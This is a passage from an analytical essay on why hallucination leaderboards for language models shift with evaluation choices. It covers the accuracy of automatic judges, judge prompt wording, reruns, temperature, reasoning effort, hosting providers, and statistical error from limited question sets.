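FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, a sensitivity of 81%, and 27 of the 203 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 13%. With these error rates, the share of summaries it flags matches a model's true hallucination rate only when the true rate is about 42%. It underestimates higher rates and overestimates lower ones. This fits the observation by Tamber and colleagues that FaithJudge flagged too few summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models. For a model that seldom hallucinates, a false-alarm rate of 13% would produce far more false alarms than there are real hallucinations, although the false-alarm rate is probably lower on easier articles.

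Tamber and colleagues also compared HHEM's and FaithJudge's rankings of the ten models with the human ranking. HHEM's had 16 inversions and FaithJudge's had six. They don't define "inversion", but if it has its usual meaning of a pair ranked in the opposite order, HHEM's ranking differed from the human one on 36% of the 45 pairs (Kendall's tau 0.29) and FaithJudge's on 13% (tau 0.73). A random ordering of ten models would have 16 or fewer inversions about one time in seven, so HHEM's ranking was not clearly better than a random one.

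The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM. Its ranking seems to come from Vectara's public leaderboard, which at the time covered many more articles than the 75 in FaithBench (Vectara has since replaced those articles). Some of the 16 inversions may therefore be due to the different articles rather than the judge. FaithJudge also had an advantage because it was given the annotators' verdicts on the same articles. It can't be used on a new article until humans have annotated several summaries of it.

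### Disagreement among humans

Tamber and colleagues found that the human ranking of the ten models also changed depending on whether they counted unwanted, questionable or benign hallucinations. Of the 750 summaries, 53% count as hallucinated if only unwanted hallucinations are included, 62% if questionable ones are added, and 73% if benign ones are added too.

How a benchmark treats benign additions changes what it measures, as does how it treats abstentions. A lawyer who needs a summary of a particular contract may object to any outside information, while somebody reading the news may be glad to learn that Porto is Portugal's second-largest city. In the "questionable" cases, by contrast, the annotators could not tell whether the article supported the summary.

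Benign additions can also make a judge stricter with some models than with others. FaithJudge flagged 40% of the benign summaries, compared with 13% of the clean ones. If an evaluator considers benign additions acceptable, the false-alarm rate would be 13% for a model that never makes them and about 27% for a model that makes them in half of its acceptable summaries. That difference is larger than the one that reversed the order of A and B above.

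Evaluators can also combine the same annotations in different ways. FaithBench originally gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had chosen, and counted "questionable" as hallucinated and "benign" as acceptable. Tamber and colleagues instead used the most severe label that a majority supported. Under the original rule, adding an annotator can raise the hallucination rate but never lower it, because a summary's label changes only if the new annotator chooses a worse one. Under a majority rule, an extra annotator can also lower the rate.

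More annotators per item would help show which labels are contested. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated thousands of ways to divide a labelling budget between items and raters, using real ratings of toxic comments, offensive language and chatbot safety. They found that reliable results often require more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five. Extra raters are needed to capture the range of opinion, but to check whether a model matches the majority view, it is generally better to spend the budget on labelling more items.

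Most hallucination labels should need fewer raters than labels for offensive comments, because whether a comment is offensive is more a matter of opinion than whether a bridge was closed for two days or three. The benign and questionable cases are closer to Korn and Welty's material, and Tamber and colleagues report that FaithBench's annotators had low agreement on those labels.

### Replacing one automatic judge with another

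Automatic judges disagree with each other and with humans. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of automatic measure on four datasets of questions and conversations. Some measures count the words that an answer shares with its source. Others compare meanings, generate questions from the answer and check them against the source, or use a trained classifier or GPT-4 as a judge. The study covered 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

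On most datasets, the measures correlated weakly or not at all. GPT-4 agreed best with human labels, scoring 0.74 on average, while random guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. A combination of five measures came close at 0.72, though on a different scale. The other measures were much less consistent. For example, a classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49, worse than guessing, on another.

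The "mirage" appeared on two datasets where most responses were hallucinated. Two of the measures agreed with each other on more than 80% of the responses there, and also largely agreed with better judges. Kulkarni and colleagues found that both measures had classified every response as a hallucination. High agreement with human labels can therefore be weak evidence that a measure detects hallucinations when most of the labels are the same. On a modern leaderboard, where most summaries contain no hallucinations, a judge that never flagged anything would also agree with most human labels.

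Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the measures gave conflicting results for some models. Weak correlation across individual responses doesn't guarantee this, because errors on single responses can cancel out. Google's Gemma models scored badly on a measure of similarity to the source but well with GPT-4 and the dialogue classifier, because they often declined to answer. An abstention has little in common with the source text, but it also contains no false claim. Switching between these measures can therefore change how abstentions are scored, just as changing an evaluator's scoring rules would.

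*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on HalluLens questions. It kept the answers of three small models fixed and replaced the language model judging them, Llama 3.1 70B, with Qwen2.5 72B. The paper compared 46 uncertainty estimators, which are methods for predicting from a model's own behaviour whether an answer is hallucinated. Their ranking hardly changed when the judge was replaced, with rank correlations between 0.906 and 0.995.

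The labels were less stable: on long answers by Mistral 7B, the two judges agreed on only 71.86% of them. So a conclusion can stay the same when the judge changes, even if more than a quarter of the labels it is based on differ. But this conclusion was about estimators, and Agnimo and colleagues did not set out to rank the three models.

Their counts for the short questions make this possible. Each model answered the same 2,000 questions, and each judge excluded the answers it classified as abstentions or impossible to verify.

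| Model | Wrong, of answers kept: Llama judge | Wrong, of answers kept: Qwen judge | Wrong-answer share: Llama judge | Wrong-answer share: Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 89.6% | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.9% | 84.0% | 83.6% | 72.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.2% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 79.8% |

Among the answers the judges kept, Mistral 7B had a slightly lower error rate than Llama 2 13B according to the Llama judge, and a slightly higher one according to the Qwen judge. Both differences could be due to chance. When wrong answers are counted as a share of all 2,000 questions, the two models rank in the same order under both judges.

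The judges largely agreed on how many answers were correct, with counts for each model differing by 25 or fewer out of 2,000. They disagreed much more about whether the remaining answers were wrong or should be set aside. The Qwen judge set aside 511 of Llama 2 7B's answers and 130 of Mistral's, while the Llama judge set aside 233 and 45. As a result, Llama 2 7B's share of wrong answers was about 13 points lower than Mistral's with the Qwen judge, but only about 2 points lower with the Llama judge. Hedged answers, like the one about Virgil van Dijk in the first section, may account for some of this difference. Agnimo and colleagues had not checked the Qwen judge against human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

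Judges from competing companies might also favour their own answers. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another on 511 summaries and other responses per model. The judges differed in strictness by a factor of up to three, but they didn't systematically favour their own answers.

| Flagged responses by | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
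| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

All three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first under two judges but finished two responses behind o3-mini-high when Gemini itself was the judge, so the reversal share for the top pair is one third. A judge may still be biased even if it doesn't rank its own answers first. However, the Gemini judge was more lenient than the o3-mini-high judge toward both models, flagging Gemini's responses 40% less often and o3-mini-high's 55% less often.

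### Rewording the instructions

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. The best evidence comes from a safety benchmark, not a hallucination test. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 potentially harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each response was harmful, using 12 prompts. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or an overall verdict, with or without giving the judge an expert persona. Each of these four combinations had three wordings with the same meaning.

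The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Most of this difference came from wording alone, as prompts with the same structure and framing differed by up to 20.1 points. The share varied by 39.6 points on copyright and by no more than 5.4 on any other topic. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm, and a slight change in wording seems to have been enough to change the judge's verdict in such cases.

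The ranking was much more stable than the rates, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between two prompts. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt. In the published rates, 13 of the 15 pairs of models never reversed order. The least stable pair was GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the lower rate under nine prompts and GLM-5 under two, with one tie, for a reversal share of 0.17. One of the three wordings made the judge stricter with most of the models, so much of the variation in the rates was a main effect of wording that did not change the order.

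The published rates may make the ranking look slightly more stable than it is. Zhang also resampled the 400 requests to test how much the ranking depended on which ones were selected. In 84% of the resamples, at least two prompts put GLM-5 and Sonnet in opposite orders. The same happened with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 in 56% of the resamples, although their order never reversed in the original data. The study had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate.

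### Running the same judge twice

An unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this on Arena-Hard, which is not a hallucination test either. The judge, GPT-4.1, compares two models' answers to each of 500 coding and mathematics prompts and decides which is better or calls a tie. Yorke kept the answers fixed, set the temperature to zero and ran the standard setup three times on the same day. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the outcomes differed between two runs. The share of items whose label changes when an identical setup runs again is called the test-retest disagreement.

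The overall score hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 outcomes that differed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most changes occurred where the two answers were close. When a separate run had rated the answers equal, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had rated one clearly better.

Some changes to the instructions had little effect on the overall score but a larger effect on individual outcomes. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the score fell by half a point, but 26.9% of the outcomes differed from the standard setup, 6.7 percentage points more than the average test-retest disagreement of the two setups. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes.

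A judge can be consistent without being accurate. When Yorke asked for only the verdict, with no reasoning, test-retest disagreement fell to between 2% and 7%. But the judge called many more ties, up from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts in the simplest version, and the overall score dropped by about four points. The setup with the fewest changes between runs was also the one whose verdicts differed most from the standard setup's. Without human labels, nobody can tell which of the two was more accurate.

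Hallucination judges should be more consistent on short factual questions than the judges in Yorke's task, because they check an answer against a known fact instead of comparing two long answers. Agnimo and colleagues found that their two judges agreed much better on short answers than on long ones. Judging whether a long summary is faithful is probably closer to Yorke's task, since the judge has to weigh many details at once.

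A one-point change in the overall score wouldn't affect a comparison between two models that are ten points apart, but it can change the ranking of models with similar scores. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the models in the experiment, ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in the three identical runs, because several other models had almost the same score. Errors that cancel out in the overall score still matter to somebody who uses the labels to find individual hallucinations, for example to correct a set of documents.

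### When a change of judge leaves the ranking intact

The largest of these judge swaps barely changed the ranking. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that mixed English, Spanish and Chinese. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers had the right meaning, and GPT-4.1 then judged the same 32,400 answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.981, and no model moved by more than two places.

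The judges gave different labels to 2,393 answers, or 7%. In nine out of ten of these cases, GPT-4.1 accepted an answer that Haiku had rejected. GPT-4.1 was more lenient with models from every company, which raised the models' scores but changed their ranking little. Haiku showed no sign of favouring other Claude models.

The ranking was more likely to stay the same under a different judge here than on most hallucination leaderboards. The models' overall success rates on the benchmark ranged from 54% to 84%, so most pairs were far apart. Zhan and colleagues also kept the same judge for the parts of the score that checked whether an answer was in the right language and followed the required format. On a leaderboard where the top ten models are within two or three points of each other, a shift of two places could change the winner.

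HHEM's 16 inversions show that a weak judge can rank models poorly even when they differ a lot. With stronger judges, the evidence mostly shows that rates change a great deal, models with very different scores keep their order, and models with close scores sometimes swap places. However, most of this evidence comes from tests of something other than hallucination.

### Making the judge more reliable

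Evaluators can reduce a judge's random errors by running it several times and taking the majority label. This costs little and shows which labels are unstable. Yorke recommends repeating every setup, because the amount of test-retest disagreement in one is a poor guide to the amount in another. But repetition can't fix a judge that makes the same mistake each time, such as rejecting every true background remark.

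A panel can fix some of those mistakes if its members make different ones. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then has a sensitivity of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. If all three always make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Tamber and colleagues combined o3-mini-high, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick and tested them on four sets of human labels. The panel's balanced accuracy was 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than its best member's on three sets and 1.6 points lower on the fourth. In another test on FaithBench, panels of three and four models scored about 80%, compared with 84% for o3-mini-high alone, because the other members were weaker. Tamber and colleagues kept a single judge for their leaderboard to save money.

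Neither repetition nor a panel shows whether the judge is stricter with one model than with another. To find out, the evaluator needs human labels on a random sample of each model's outputs. A pooled sample isn't enough, since a judge with 90% overall accuracy may still have twice as high a false-alarm rate on one model as on another. The samples also have to be fairly large, because even with 200 hallucination-free summaries from each model, a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% would be barely distinguishable from chance. Labelling that many outputs for every model on a leaderboard would be expensive, but an evaluator could do it for the few models at the top, where the judge's errors are most likely to decide the order.

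## Sampling settings, repeated runs and chance

Even if the questions, prompt and judge stay the same, a second run can give a different score because the tested model may answer differently. Some of this variation is chance, which an evaluator can average out with more questions or runs. The rest comes from the sampling settings, and adding questions doesn't remove it.

### How the settings work

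A language model assigns a score to every possible next piece of text, or token, and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature, *T*, enters at this step. The formula, which *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) sets out, divides each score *l* by *T*:

probability of token *i* = exp(*l*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*l*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

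Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they have 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they have 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Top-p, another common setting, removes unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, the model samples only from the most likely tokens that together reach 90%, which in this example are the first two at a temperature of 1.

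A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If a model slightly favours the correct answer, Wout Weghorst, over Virgil van Dijk as the scorer against Argentina, a temperature of zero makes it right every time instead of most of the time, but if it slightly favours van Dijk, it is wrong every time. Over thousands of questions, these effects may largely cancel out.

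Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text they write to work through a question before answering.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers from a model on a company's servers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. That order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which such technical differences shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

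### Temperature

The most direct evidence on current models comes from *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Temperature barely changed two models' hallucination rates when averaged over the four subjects. GLM-4.7's rate was 77.1% at temperature 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 60.0% at 0 and 59.6% at 1. Rates within a subject changed more, but did not consistently rise or fall with temperature. For example, GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions was 67.7% at 0, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1.

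Results for small models are mixed on whether raising the temperature increases hallucination. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B described molecules less accurately as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), where GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, detected hallucinations fell from 2.48 per output at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. That drop is smaller than one standard error, because the number varied widely between outputs and the counts imply only 25 outputs per setting. With the paper's safeguards switched on, the total rose instead, from three hallucinations to six.

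None of these experiments tested enough models to show how often temperature changes a ranking. If *HalluHard*'s shifts of half a point or less are typical, only nearly tied models would swap places. Evaluators often can't give every model the same temperature. *HalluHard* used zero for most models, but the GPT models it tested don't offer the setting, and Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1.

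### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort has a much larger effect. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models at several levels of effort on three factual recall tests. More effort rarely improved accuracy much, but it often changed the wrong-answer share, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. On 800 SimpleQA questions, going from low to high effort raised the share by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5, but lowered it by 4.4 for Grok-3 mini.

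Most of these changes occurred because the models became more or less willing to answer. At high effort, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were on questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained in 93% of cases and gave the right answer in the rest. In one reasoning text, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that somebody had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year.

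Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with reasoning off, or at its minimum, and with a modest amount of reasoning. The table shows each model's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA.

| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 30.0% |
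| GPT-5 mini | 82.4% | 40.6% |

GPT-5 comes first in both columns, but 8 of the 15 pairs of models swap places, so the two rankings are practically unrelated (Kendall's tau −0.07). In two of the eight pairs, the models are so close with reasoning on that chance could explain the swap. Zhao and colleagues also used different prompts. They told four of the six models to answer only when sure, but dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of the questions when given it. Among the other four models, three of the six pairs still swap.

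Other benchmarks show smaller effects. On legal questions in *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 without reasoning had a hallucination rate of 46.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 44.7% to 46.2%, which varied with effort. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's rate fell to between 25.7% and 33.5%, at least 11 points lower than Opus's. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against an artificial world, reports rates of 4.8% to 5.0% for GPT-5.5 and 7.2% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so GPT-5.5 is ahead whichever effort levels are compared. But on questions about causes, Sonnet did better when neither model reasoned (19.7% against 24.5%) and slightly worse when both used high effort (25.9% against 24.7%).

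Even for a single model, whether more reasoning effort raises or lowers hallucination can depend on the test. On *PhantomBench* (2026), which examines what models do when they lack knowledge, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. At medium and high effort, it also often reached the length limit before finishing. Such limits can make a model look more careful than it is. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, when limited to 256 reasoning tokens, sometimes ran out before reaching a conclusion and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning about one such question and gave a confident wrong answer.

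Reasoning effort changes how much the user pays and how long the answer takes, so it isn't an arbitrary choice like the wording of a prompt. The most informative approach is to treat each setting as a separate product, as Artificial Analysis does. But "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning at different companies, so no comparison at "equal effort" is entirely neutral. The effect of more reasoning may also depend on whether the model can look things up. On a set of hard research questions, more reasoning cut GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% when it had a search tool, but raised it by over 10 percentage points when it didn't.

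### Hosting providers

Epoch AI calls the choice of hosting provider the biggest source of variation in benchmark results, especially for models that anyone can download. It ran models including GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss-120b through many providers on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and found differences for every model. Some providers returned empty answers or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. The reasoning setting did not reach Amazon's service through the intermediary relaying the requests, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same there at "low", "medium" and "high". Such faults affected newer models, which people most want to compare, more than older ones.

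These faults could have the opposite effect on hallucination tests, which Epoch AI did not run. An empty answer lowers a model's score on a science test, but the judge instructions that Jackson and colleagues wrote for AA-Omniscience give an empty response as an example of "not attempted". If a provider lost one answer in ten, the model's share of wrong answers would fall by about a tenth, and the model would seem to hallucinate less. Evaluators can catch this by counting empty and cut-off answers separately from real abstentions.

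### The error from a limited number of questions

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that people might ask. If a model hallucinates on a share *h* of *n* independent items, the standard error of that share is √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*). About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. When two models answer separate sets of *n* items, the interval for the difference between them is:

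(*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>) ± 1.96 × √(*h*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *h*<sub>A</sub>)/*n* + *h*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *h*<sub>B</sub>)/*n*)

If two independently measured hallucination rates are both around 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is ±1.9 points with 1,000 items each and ±0.7 with 7,700, roughly the size of Vectara's pool of articles. Halving the interval requires four times as many items.

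Models with similar hallucination rates will often appear in the wrong order by chance. Suppose A's true rate is 5% and B's is 5.5%. If each model is tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, B will appear better about 31% of the time. Two evaluators who each draw their own items will contradict each other about 43% of the time, even if they agree on every other choice. With 7,700 items per model, B will appear better about 8% of the time.

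The formula understates the error when items are related. *HalluHard* checks up to 1,500 claims per subject, but they come from only 100 conversations, and a model may repeat an invented reference in a later turn. For a rate of 45%, the standard error would be 1.3 points if all 1,500 claims were independent, and 5 points if all the claims in a conversation were right or wrong together. The true standard error lies between the two, so the differences in GLM-4.7's results on legal questions across temperatures could easily be chance.

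### Comparing models on the same questions

Benchmarks normally give every model the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and a sample with too many hard questions raises both rates. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared error. Only the items on which the two models differ affect the result. If *x* is the share of items where only A hallucinates and *y* the share where only B does, the difference is *x* − *y*, with this standard error:

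√((*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²)/*n*)

The table shows the resulting 95% intervals, in percentage points, for two models that each hallucinate on 5% of items.

| Items | Separate items | Same items, 3 in 5 hallucinations shared | Same items, 4 in 5 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±1.2 | ±0.9 |
| 7,700 | ±0.7 | ±0.4 | ±0.3 |

Suppose model A hallucinates on 50 of 1,000 items and model B on 60, including 30 items on which both do. A's one-point lead then comes from the 50 items on which only one model hallucinates, 20 for A and 30 for B. Fifty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the lead is weak evidence that A hallucinates less. To do this calculation, readers need each model's result on each item, not just its overall percentage.

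Sampling error in the questions can't explain every reversal. If two models swap places when an evaluator rewords the prompt but keeps the same questions, the swap comes from the new wording or from random variation in the answers. To tell which, the evaluator can run the original setup several times and count how often the models swap places.

### What more questions cannot fix

Messing compares all these sources of variation using variance decomposition. He runs every combination of questions, prompts, temperatures, models and repeats, and uses a statistical model to estimate how much of the variance comes from each factor and each pair of factors. He treats questions, prompt wordings and repeats as samples from a larger population, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. Temperature and the choice of model are fixed decisions, and he recommends reporting how much the result depends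 on them.

| Data | Largest components of the variance |
|---|---|
| Safety labels: 141 responses, 3 judges | Judges disagreeing about particular responses, 44% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test: 200 questions, 3 models | Question difficulty within subjects, 43%; models finding different questions hard, 21%; repeats, 20% |
| Political ratings from 1 to 5: 150 responses, 3 judges | Differences between responses, 72% |
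| Political comparisons of two responses: 150 items, 3 judges | Repeats, 31%; judges disagreeing about particular items, 30%; overall differences between judges, 21% |

None of the four is a hallucination test. MMLU is the closest to factual recall, and it is the only one in which Messing varied the prompts and temperatures of the tested models. In the other three, he varied those of the judges. The safety labels resemble a faithfulness test, since a judge rates each response and only about 6% of the ratings were "unsafe". Temperature contributed very little in either MMLU or the safety labels.

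Messing advises spending a budget first on more items, then on more judges, and only then on extra prompts and repeats. For the safety labels, doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average score by 39%, while using one judge instead of three would raise it by 106%. A pilot with 30 items, two prompts and three repeats costs less than a dollar and usually shows which source of variation matters most.

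He also shows why a large benchmark can be misleadingly precise. In a simulation, he calculated ordinary 95% intervals from a single prompt, judge and temperature. The intervals contained the true average across all the configurations 45% of the time with 20 items, but only 5% of the time with 2,000. The extra items narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result of one arbitrary configuration.

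Messing's advice is mainly about the precision of one average score, and different considerations apply when comparing two models. Question difficulty, the largest source of variance on MMLU, cancels out when both models answer the same questions. His figures imply that this reduces the standard error from questions and repeats by about a third. Running each question ten times would also help more in a comparison, cutting that error by 25% for the difference between two models but by only 9% for a single model's score.

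The choice of prompt matters more than its share of the variance suggests. On MMLU, only 1.5% of the total variance comes from some prompts suiting one model better than another, but adding questions doesn't reduce this component. With 200 questions and one prompt, it would contribute about 6 points to the standard error of a difference between two models, compared with about 2.4 from questions and repeats. Averaging over five prompts would reduce the 6 points to about 3. These estimates are rough because they come from five prompts and three models, and the prompts had little effect on two of the three. The choice of prompt would matter much less than average in a comparison of those two.

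### One run or several

Jackson and colleagues ran each model through AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions only once for their November 2025 results. They justified this by running a sample of models ten times and finding that the standard deviation of each model's Omniscience Index was below 0.005. They don't say which models they sampled or what scale the 0.005 is on.

A standard deviation of 0.005 is implausibly small on the index's scale of −100 to 100. A single answer that changes from an abstention to a correct answer moves the index by 100/6,000, or about 0.017 points, so a model would have to get practically the same total in all ten runs. Jackson and colleagues probably calculated the standard deviation before multiplying by 100, on a scale from −1 to 1, in which case it equals 0.5 index points. This fits Messing's data, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points if AA-Omniscience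 answers vary between repeats as much as MMLU answers did.

On this reading, one run is enough to separate models that are several points apart. But the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points, so single runs could rank two models in the wrong order about a quarter of the time if their true scores differ by half a point. This assumes that the unnamed models are typical of the rest.

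The ten repetitions used the same questions, so they don't show how much the score depends on which questions the benchmark contains. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the standard error from sampling 6,000 questions is about 1.1 points, twice the variation between runs. The model's lead of more than four points over Grok 4 is too large to be due to either kind of chance. The repetitions also don't show the effect of other prompts, judges or providers, which could shift the score in every run.

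The choice of questions seems to matter little for the broad ranking. When Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models. But models with similar scores can still swap places. At one point in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra on "high" effort first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on "xhigh" effort, both with 43. These gaps are too small to establish which of the three is best, or that extra reasoning made GPT-6 Astra worse.

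Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and plots a band of one standard error on each side of the average, which should contain the true score about two thirds of the time. Repeats are more useful on this test because it has only 198 questions. In a separate Epoch AI experiment, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures, and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much.

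The result also depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. Averaging the scores gives a more precise estimate of how the model normally performs. Taking the most common answer to each question measures how the model performs with voting, whereas most users ask only once. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over 15 answers lowered GPT-5 mini's wrong-answer share by 8 points, mostly by turning wrong answers into abstentions.

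## Studies that vary several choices at once

Most experiments on evaluation choices change one choice and hold the rest fixed, so they can miss reversals that appear only when two choices change together, as in the imaginary grid of eight configurations. Two studies from 2026 varied several choices at once and included TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions. Their main experiments used a multiple-choice version, which is an imperfect test of hallucination because a model that picks the true answer from a list might still write a false one when given no options.

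### Three small models and 48 configurations

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) compared three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on 295 TruthfulQA questions. They used four prompts: the question alone, or the question with an instruction to be careful and honest, with detailed instructions, or with a request for step-by-step reasoning. They also varied the temperature (0, 0.3 or 0.7), the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five) and the scoring method.

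Under free-text scoring, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer it chose. Under probability scoring, the evaluator calculates how likely the model is to produce each of the listed answers and treats the most likely one as its choice. Temperature doesn't affect this calculation, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 free-text configurations and 4 × 3 = 12 probability configurations, or 48 in total.

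For the least stable pair of models, 23 of the 48 configurations went against the majority verdict, a reversal share of 0.479. Two evaluators who each picked a configuration at random would disagree on the pair's order about half the time. Five of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared in the grid. The average Kendall's tau between two configurations was 0.05, so the ranking under one was almost useless for predicting the ranking under another.

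Li and colleagues found less precedent in published evaluations for the step-by-step prompt and the temperature of 0.7. Without these options, 27 configurations remain. They produce four orderings, and the largest reversal share falls to 0.407. The instability therefore doesn't depend on the more unusual options.

The scores varied even more than the rankings might suggest. Qwen's ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%. If a customer required a score of at least 50%, Mistral would pass in 24 of the 48 configurations.

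Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance in the free-text scores each factor explained. The models' different average levels explained 25.4%, and the main effects of the implementation (prompt, temperature and examples) explained 18.7%. TruthfulQA was the only one of the four benchmarks in this analysis on which the model mattered more than the implementation, and even that comparison is uncertain. When they resampled the configurations, the model's share ranged from about 15% to 43% and the implementation's from 11% to 33%. Interactions, which are the only effects that can reverse a ranking, explained another 41.0%. But that figure includes interactions between the prompt and the other settings, which affect every model alike, so the part that could reverse a ranking is smaller.

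### What the two ways of scoring measure

The narrowest version of the grid has two prompts, a temperature of zero and no worked examples. It shows how much the results depend on the scoring.

| Prompt | Scoring | Order of the models, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Free text | Yi, Mistral, Qwen |
| Detailed instructions | Free text | Qwen, Yi, Mistral |
| Bare question | Probability | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
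| Detailed instructions | Probability | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

Yi beats Mistral under both prompts when the models write their answers, but loses under both when the evaluator compares probabilities. An evaluator who pooled the results from both methods would report a reversal share of 0.5 for this pair, the highest possible, even though the ranking never reverses within either method.

Probability scoring and free-text scoring measure different things. A model can give the true answer the highest probability among the listed ones and still write something else, for example because of how it interprets the instructions or because its reasoning leads to another answer. Free-text scoring is closer to what users care about, since they only see what the model writes, while probability scoring is closer to a test of what the model has learned. Like the treatment of abstentions, this choice changes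 the question, and Del Giudice and Gangestad would analyse the two sets of results separately.

In the full grid, all 12 probability configurations gave the same ordering, so the reversal share was zero for every pair. They agree partly because temperature doesn't vary in probability scoring, which leaves fewer choices. The 36 free-text configurations gave four orderings, and the largest reversal share was 0.361 (13 of 36). The combined grid has five orderings, so free-text scoring never produced the one from probability scoring.

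The figures also suggest how mixing the methods raised the share to 0.479. Suppose Yi beat Mistral in 23 of the free-text configurations and lost in 13. If Mistral also won all 12 probability configurations, it would win a majority of the combined grid, 25 to 23, although Yi won nearly two thirds of the configurations in which the models wrote an answer.

So 0.361 is the more meaningful figure for someone who reads a model's answers. It is still high, since more than a third of the free-text configurations contradicted the majority on at least one pair of models, even though they all scored written answers.

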